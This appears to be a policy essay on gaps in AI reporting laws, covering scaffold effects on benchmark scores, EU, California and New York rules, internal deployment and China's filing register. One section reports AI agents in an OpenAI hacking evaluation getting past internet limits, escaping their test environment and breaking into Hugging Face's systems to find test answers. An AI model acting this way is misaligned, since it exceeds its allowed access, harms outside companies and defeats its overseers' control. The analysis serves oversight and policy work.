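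When one company makes both models, reports on the teacher can partly substitute for reports on the student. The teacher's test results give a rough upper limit for the student's, and the company could add the student's scores with little extra work. If another developer makes the student, reports on the teacher are a poor substitute. That developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to train on and can leave out every refusal, so the teacher's safeguards may not carry over. The teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

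The original act nevertheless required the teacher's developer to describe, in its safety protocol, tests of whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance reasonably argued that the maker of an open model cannot predict what strangers will do with it. But the student's developer knows which models the student learned from, and New York could have required that developer to name them. A company that had distilled without permission would be tempted to leave the teacher out, but the original act already prohibited knowingly misleading omissions, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

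## ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Code: capability from the software around a model

In November 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3% in the organization's standard test software and 100% in software adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference came from the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness.

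### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested that earlier model. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game grows too long, the adapted scaffold condenses it, a step called compaction.

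OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out each game again. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

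The two scores in the best-known comparison for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that used different reasoning settings as well as different scaffolds. ARC Prize's full results separate the effects of these two differences.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
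| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With o3, a higher score took far more computation, but here the better scaffold also cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on games that both setups solved. An authority that counted training and inference compute together would have recorded a lower total for the higher score.

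But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's test, though on a different set of games, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal.

Published scores can hide the change of setup. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one score per model, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score comes from the standard scaffold, while only the adapted scaffold produced anything close to the September score. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over GPT-5.6.

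François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can turn on but rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible for a contest, but a regulator has less reason to care about fairness between companies. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get.

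### What the parts of a scaffold do

A scaffold runs the model in a loop. At each step, it builds a prompt from the task and a record of earlier steps, carries out any action specified in the model's output, and adds the result to the record for the next prompt.

Tools determine which actions a model can take. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Adding tools does not always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

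A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so besides compaction, a scaffold can let it keep files as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that recorded each game's confirmed rules, the ideas they had ruled out and scripts they could reuse. The system used an open model from the Qwen family, had no internet access and ran for nine hours on one graphics card. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Frieder also compressed the model and retrained its weights for some submissions, so the scaffold accounts for only part of the score.

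A scaffold can also separate planning from action. In one common design, the model first writes a plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with the plan as input. In another, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the steps, and a rater reviews the work and can send it back. One model can play all three roles with different prompts.

Several agents can also work in parallel. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Frieder had independent agents write and test candidate programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspected and revised the results. Such designs overlap with inference scaling because more agents use more tokens.

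### Claude Code and a benchmark that changed in a week

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming scaffold, software that gives a Claude model access to files, a command line and other tools. Epoch AI cites it as an example of a product that gained capability through design and integration, without additional training compute.

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. Researchers who run Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 using their own scaffold. About a week later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them that the model did far better in Claude Code, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* give these results:

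| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.78% | $87 |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.22% | $169 |
| Opus 4.5 | HAL Generalist Agent | 33.33% | $127 |
| Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.22% | $332 |

On CORE-Bench Hard, moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score exactly as much as replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. Replacing the model requires a new release report if the new model is above the threshold, whereas moving to Claude Code changes only the software. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page records that the researchers declared the benchmark solved after correcting some grading errors by hand.

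### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Claude Code differs from Princeton's scaffolds in many ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and registered the hypotheses in advance. Five models answered 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds: a simple loop, a planner followed by an executor, and the planner-actor-rater design.

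On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong answers. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to planning or checking.

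Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds. Figures in a 2026 survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, are closer to what Starace expected. On software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the survey's figures mix model versions, and scores as high as Opus's have less room to vary.

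*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points. The test used 15 customer-service tasks with one attempt at each, so the gap amounts to four tasks and is weak evidence by itself.

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest argument, that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar ability. On the programming test SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. They say an experiment that varied both models and scaffolds would count against their thesis if it found that the model mattered more.

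Five months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported such a result after running three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. One model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of the scaffolds. The choice of scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

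I think these results are compatible.

Scores differ most where one scaffold lacked something the task required, such as memory in ARC-AGI-3. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, even the simplest scaffold let the model run commands and read the output, which is most of what a programming task needs. A score from one competent scaffold may therefore be a fair guide to familiar programming work but a poor one to a new kind of task.

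### The compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, before most of these products existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to express such improvements in the unit that thresholds use. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

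gain = C* / C

C is the compute that trained the model, and C* is the compute a similar model would need to match the improved score without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations scores 40% on a test, and a search tool raises its score to 55%. If a similar model without the tool would need 10^26 operations to score 55%, the gain is 5, but the first model's official compute total does not change.

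Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and the generation of training data. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

A gain applies to one task, so multiplying a model's training compute by 5 doesn't give its true size. A search tool, for example, helps with obscure facts but does little for algebra. In some cases the measure may have no sensible value. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might never reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, however much compute its developer used to train it.

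### Models and systems in the law

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. According to its recitals, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and Codex running it is a system. The 10^25 threshold and the notice to the Commission apply to the model. The duties for a system depend mostly on its purpose, so there are heavy duties for software that screens job applicants but usually few for a general programming agent, however capable it is.

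The Act calls a company that builds a system on a model a "downstream provider". It can also become the provider of a modified model, but the Commission's criterion for that is that the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't meet this criterion, however good the scaffold is.

The EU AI Act does not completely separate models from the systems built on them. When the Commission decides on its own initiative whether to classify a model as a systemic risk, the Act lets it consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

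California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a "new frontier model" or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. A company could therefore base that decision only on changes to the weights.

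The statute probably doesn't count the software around a model as part of the model, although it defines an AI model as a kind of "system", which an official could read to include that software. A frontier model must also be a foundation model trained on broad data, and nobody trains a scaffold that way. The definition of "deploy" also covers making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests that the other software is not part of the model.

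These definitions matter because scaffolds change at different times from models, and other companies often build them. OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and the maker of another agent, Devin, put the model into its own scaffold the same day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI had updated Codex three months later, California might not have required a second report. Devin's maker would not have to report on its scaffold, because California's duties apply to companies that train frontier models. Outside companies can also get better results from a model than its developer does. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as the best verified solution of its kind.

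### Whether tests before release can cover this

Defenders of reports on individual models can reply that careful developers already test with strong scaffolds. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to testing with tools and scaffolds that match a model's expected use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* supports this reply for programming, where a developer that tries two or three good scaffolds will probably find most of the capability that current software can get from the model.

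However, it is hard to know in advance whether a scaffold is strong. Princeton's researchers used a scaffold made for CORE-Bench, but an outsider nearly doubled their score. The effort evaluators put into scaffolds also varies. Starace notes that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. METR treats its published results as lower bounds.

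Nobody can test a model with a scaffold that does not exist yet. Starace cites research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-repair test with little work on the scaffold and 62.2% with much more. If Anthropic had reported only the lower score at release, later builders could have nearly doubled it without changing the weights.

A developer can allow for future software improvements with a safety margin. For example, it could assume they will add 20 points and take the precautions suited to the higher score. But past improvements are a poor guide to the right margin, since they range from almost nothing in programming to 36 points for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. A margin large enough for ARC-AGI-3 would be excessive for most other tests, and the authority still wouldn't know when the improvement arrived.

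The problem might shrink as models get better at managing their own notes. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between the best scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups fell from 37 points to 30. But the score on the adapted setup was already almost 100%, so any improvement on the standard setup had to narrow the gap.

### Reporting a range and testing again

The cheapest remedy is to report more than one result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both of its setups. Starace's design would require 1,251 runs for one model. The ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, which is little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

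An average across scaffolds would understate a model's dangerous abilities, because a malicious user will choose whichever scaffold works best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scaffolds can solve different tasks without one being better overall, so even the highest score from a single scaffold can be too low. If two scaffolds each solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks and 30 of those are the same, someone with both can solve 70. A useful report would therefore count every task the model solved in any scaffold and list the tools, memory and token budget behind each result.

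A range goes out of date as easily as a single score, so the developer also has to test again. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already commit to updating a model report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to additional tools. They also commit to updating the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California sets no such schedule for its transparency reports.

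Six months is a long time compared with the week in which the CORE-Bench result changed. A better rule would keep the schedule but also require the developer to repeat the tests when it gives its own product major new tools or memory, or when a credible outside result is well above the one in its report. The second condition matters more, because the developer doesn't control other companies' scaffolds and may have no other reason to look at them.

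### Duties for the companies that build agents

Some of the responsibility could fall on downstream developers. Ansari distinguishes between the company that trains a model, the company that serves it, and whoever builds the scaffold. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who favor starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the model's developer, and regulating downstream developers directly only later.

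That order makes sense for small builders. One scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives the model a single tool, and many programmers could write something similar, so a duty on every builder would produce many reports about trivial software. A narrower duty could require companies with many customers to tell the model's developer and the authority if their agent completed a dangerous task that the developer's report had described as beyond the model. At present the EU Act mainly moves information in the other direction, by requiring model providers to give documentation to downstream companies.

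Such a duty would work only if downstream companies ran the tests. Few have the expertise to test whether a product helps people make biological weapons, and a company that expected bad results might choose not to test. The model's developer could supply the tests, or run them itself on the largest products.

Governments could also register large deployments of agents. The trigger might be the number of agents an operator runs at once, or the number of outside accounts and computers those agents can control. Each entry would name the operator, the model, the tools and a person who can stop the agents. A register that covered only services for customers would miss the agents that laboratories use internally.

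Cloud companies and model providers could help to find operators who fail to register, since they know their largest customers. Ansari notes that identity checks are harder for inference than for training, because requests are small, numerous and often automated. An operator could also split its agents among several providers or run an open model on its own hardware. One graphics card was enough for Frieder's system. The number of agents is also a poor measure of danger, because the register would include ten thousand agents that process invoices but omit a single agent that can break into a power company's network.

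## OpenAI's unreleased research model and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

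A rule that requires a report at release never applies to such a model, however capable it is. Internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that built it, also delays reports on models that are later released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
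|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet when it should not |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service, takes it offline, and restarts hacking evaluations two days later |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
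| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report names the internal-only prototype as the main driver |

Some OpenAI staff learned in late May that agents were getting past the limits on their internet access. This first warning came more than six weeks before the intrusion and eight weeks before OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion itself before July 19 or 20, because it did not know about it until then. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time how significant the agents' behavior was.

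### California's four kinds of incident

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force that July. It did not require a transparency report on the prototype, because developers must publish one only when they make a model available to a third party. The statute's definition of deployment, in Counsel Stack's copy, also excludes giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI could therefore have given the prototype to outside testers without publishing a report.

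The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. It lists four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What else the statute requires | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Death or bodily injury | Not covered |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not covered |
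| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Not covered, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each condition for deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they could find to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

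The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law differently and describes it as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

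Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the intrusion did little financial damage and injured nobody. The argument that the intrusion met this condition is stronger than they allow. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists the conduct that can create it, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the intrusion arguably involved both. However, the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and one intrusion with limited harm is weak evidence of a risk that large.

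California took the narrow view and said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had told KQED that he still considered the law strong. By September, he said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

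Even a mandatory report might have revealed little. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An official would also want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how the models differed from public ones, how long detection took, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily covered much of this in its August report.

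### The summaries on internal use

SB 53 does have one duty that can cover unreleased models. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The developers' published safety frameworks must also describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight.

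If OpenAI files at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary on June 30, more than a week before the intrusion, could have mentioned both the late-May signal and the alert from three days before the filing. But a summary covers only the assessments a company has made, and OpenAI's on-call staff had just advised against stopping the evaluation. The next summary would have arrived at the end of September, a month after the public report. Since the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's contained.

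It is also unclear whether testing a prototype counts as "internal use". SB 53 requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but it does not define "extensively". A company could say that a model that is only being tested is still in development. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company has a reason to assess less, or less carefully, if it must report on its assessments but no law sets a minimum standard for them.

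### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never reaches the market

The EU Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Hugging Face intrusion fits these categories poorly. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the intrusion better because it gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

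Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model kept inside the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and under a recital, providers' obligations apply once the model is on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap because the models that escaped control were in internal testing. If that reading is right, a developer could argue that it owes no notice at 10^25 FLOP for a model it never puts on the market. The EU's compute trigger would then depend on release as well.

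Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the Act can apply to a model used only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It covers a model on its own only if the model is on the market, but under a recital, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Commission's guidelines also give using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. An unreleased model inside a coding agent that staff use every day would therefore fall under the Act.

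| Situation | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|
| Developer is still training or testing the model, and nobody uses it for work | Outside the Act |
| Developer builds and uses a small model only to study how models fail | Outside, as scientific research |
| Staff in Europe use an agent built on an unreleased model | Inside |
| Staff abroad use the agent, and colleagues in Europe use its results | Arguably inside |

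The exception for scientific research covers only models that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose. To separate scientific from product research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which counts work as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Training a small model to demonstrate a failure would qualify as scientific research, but improving the training methods for the next commercial model would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because some purely scientific projects are enormous.

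The main obstacle to Pistillo's reading is an exemption in the recital it depends on. Under that exemption, the obligations should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A model that sorts internal documents would clearly qualify, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next product probably would not.

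Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. The Hugging Face incident is still a hard case for this side. OpenAI describes the work as routine testing of a prototype, and Pistillo accepts that the Act exempts testing before a model goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems.

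Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that the intrusion also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the Act did not apply.

### What the authorities were told

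OpenAI informed European regulators, according to Bastians and Herbosch, but the timing is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of unclear origin, quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. If so, the Commission heard from OpenAI by July 21, within about a day of the company making the connection. In the United States, according to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them.

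The AI Office later sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Two smaller incidents show that reporting practice is unsettled. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. But it filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company.

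California used its general legal powers. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can require far more detail than an SB 53 report, but an attorney general has to know about an incident before investigating it.

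In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 before the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom proposed baseline standards and outside oversight in November, and lawmakers and legal experts in Europe have debated whether to narrow the testing exemption, but all of these changes are still proposals.

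### The gaps that Kwon and Casper identified

Kwon and Casper described most of these problems in January 2026, six months before the intrusion. They compared the EU Act and its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and found that all are based on an idea from product regulation, that a company first develops a product and then puts it on the market.

As a result, it is unclear what the laws cover. A model that helps build its successor does useful work for the company and is also part of research, so its developer can choose the description that carries fewer duties. Under the EU's code, companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

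Under these laws, companies also assess models at fixed points, while internal models can change every day. A company might test a model in January, then train it further on its own code, connect it to other systems and split it into several versions. Each change may be too small to count as material under the company's own criteria, although together they make the model much more capable. Officials would then have their first chance to notice in the March quarterly summary, which need not include any test data.

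The most important gap for reporting is that outsiders have no independent source of information about internal models, whereas customers, researchers and competitors all examine released ones. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model exists. New York's register will list the companies to ask, but not their models. In Europe, signatories to the code prepare a detailed report on each model they place on the market, but for an internal model regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework.

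The intrusion became public so quickly because Hugging Face detected it on its own. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, as they did in late June, no outsider would have had anything to detect.

### When internal models do AI research

An unreleased model can affect the public without attacking anyone, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. According to Kwon and Casper, internal use helps determine how capable the next public models are and when they are released.

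Each improvement can speed up work on the next, so a reporting schedule that was adequate last year may be too slow this year. If a company's models began to improve twice as fast as before, the three months between quarterly summaries would contain as much progress as six months used to. A company that kept a model to itself for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would then be ahead of the public by what used to be a year of progress.

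Outside evaluators have started to examine this kind of acceleration, and METR's publications include an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Earlier, in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case was a survey about model use, and METR criticized its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation. A quarterly summary to California could have included the same conclusion but left out the survey, and the official reading it would have been unable to find these faults.

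### The case against reporting unfinished models

Researchers constantly train and change experimental models, and most of these models never matter to anyone else. Having to report each one would take up researchers' time and might discourage useful experiments. Kwon and Casper accept this and also take the risk of leaks seriously. Reports could reach competitors through a security breach or a public-records request. Foreign governments already have good reason to target the most capable internal models, and an office that held detailed reports from every leading company would be an attractive target too.

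Periodic reporting would avoid much of the burden behind the objection. A quarterly report could cover all of a company's significant internal models, with their test results, the tools and systems they can reach, and any safeguards the company has switched off. The company would not have to decide each week whether a small change had created a new model. Arnold and Llerena note that METR also favors periodic reports because they remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a release.

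The risk of leaks is a reason to limit what goes into a report and who reads it. An official who wants to know what a model can do rarely needs its weights, its code or the details of its training. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. The office would still need secure systems and staff who understand the reports. Too much secrecy also causes problems. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, because federal agencies are usually better able to act on a national security risk.

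### What would have triggered a report in time

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, regardless of what the company calls it. A company might have to report when it relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The last condition would have covered OpenAI's prototype from its first hacking evaluation. But developers routinely switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so this condition would also apply to almost every serious safety test. It would work better as an item in a quarterly report than as a reason for an urgent one. A rule requiring a report once a company has used a set total amount of computation to run a model would be easier to check, but less closely tied to risk.

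Arnold and Llerena would require basic reports of incidents that are unexpected, indicate advanced capability in a dangerous field, or reveal a failure of safety or security, even when nobody has suffered harm. They would keep rapid deadlines for the most severe incidents and accept slower reports on many others, including events like the Hugging Face breach. The next table shows when reports would have been due if the existing state deadlines had applied to all such events, counting from the day OpenAI's staff saw each sign.

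| What OpenAI saw | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Monitoring alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Compromised internal service, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Link to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The intrusion ran from July 11 to 13. With a 72-hour deadline, any of the first three signs would have led to a report before it began. With a 15-day deadline, only the late-May sign would have. Under a rule limited to attacks on outside companies, the first report would have come after OpenAI had already told the public.

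An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's responders knew about the June alert and let the evaluation continue, and an official with less information might well have agreed with them. But an authority that had received two or three such reports could have asked why the same problem kept recurring. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, the authority would also have known which company to call, four days before OpenAI itself made the connection.

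The rule would depend on staff recognizing a failure and telling the right person, which did not happen reliably at OpenAI. SB 53 already requires large developers to give employees who handle these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. New York's law has no equivalent. A legislature could also require companies to name one person who receives every report of a model getting past its controls. It could start the reporting period when any employee discovers the failure, because otherwise a company would have more time to report if warnings never reached its leaders.

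## China's public-service register and US pre-release access

OpenAI's prototype triggered no release report because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. Yet China and the US federal government both examine AI models mainly when developers plan to release them, and neither considers how much compute was used in training. China requires companies to file many AI services before opening them to the public. The United States asks developers to hand over their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to outsiders.

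### What companies file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must file if a service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. These terms come from older rules for forums, chat groups and live streaming. They describe a service's possible influence on the public, not how capable its model is.

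A provider files its own model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company registers with the local office if its application only calls a model that someone else has filed.

| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added in January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
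| Total on October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator now completes more than two filings a day.

A filing contains a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The supporting technical document, TC260-003 (2024), sets minimums of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

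These tests measure a service's responses to its users. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for risks such as malware and biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. A model could meet every numerical requirement and still be excellent at breaking into computer systems, and the filing would not show it.

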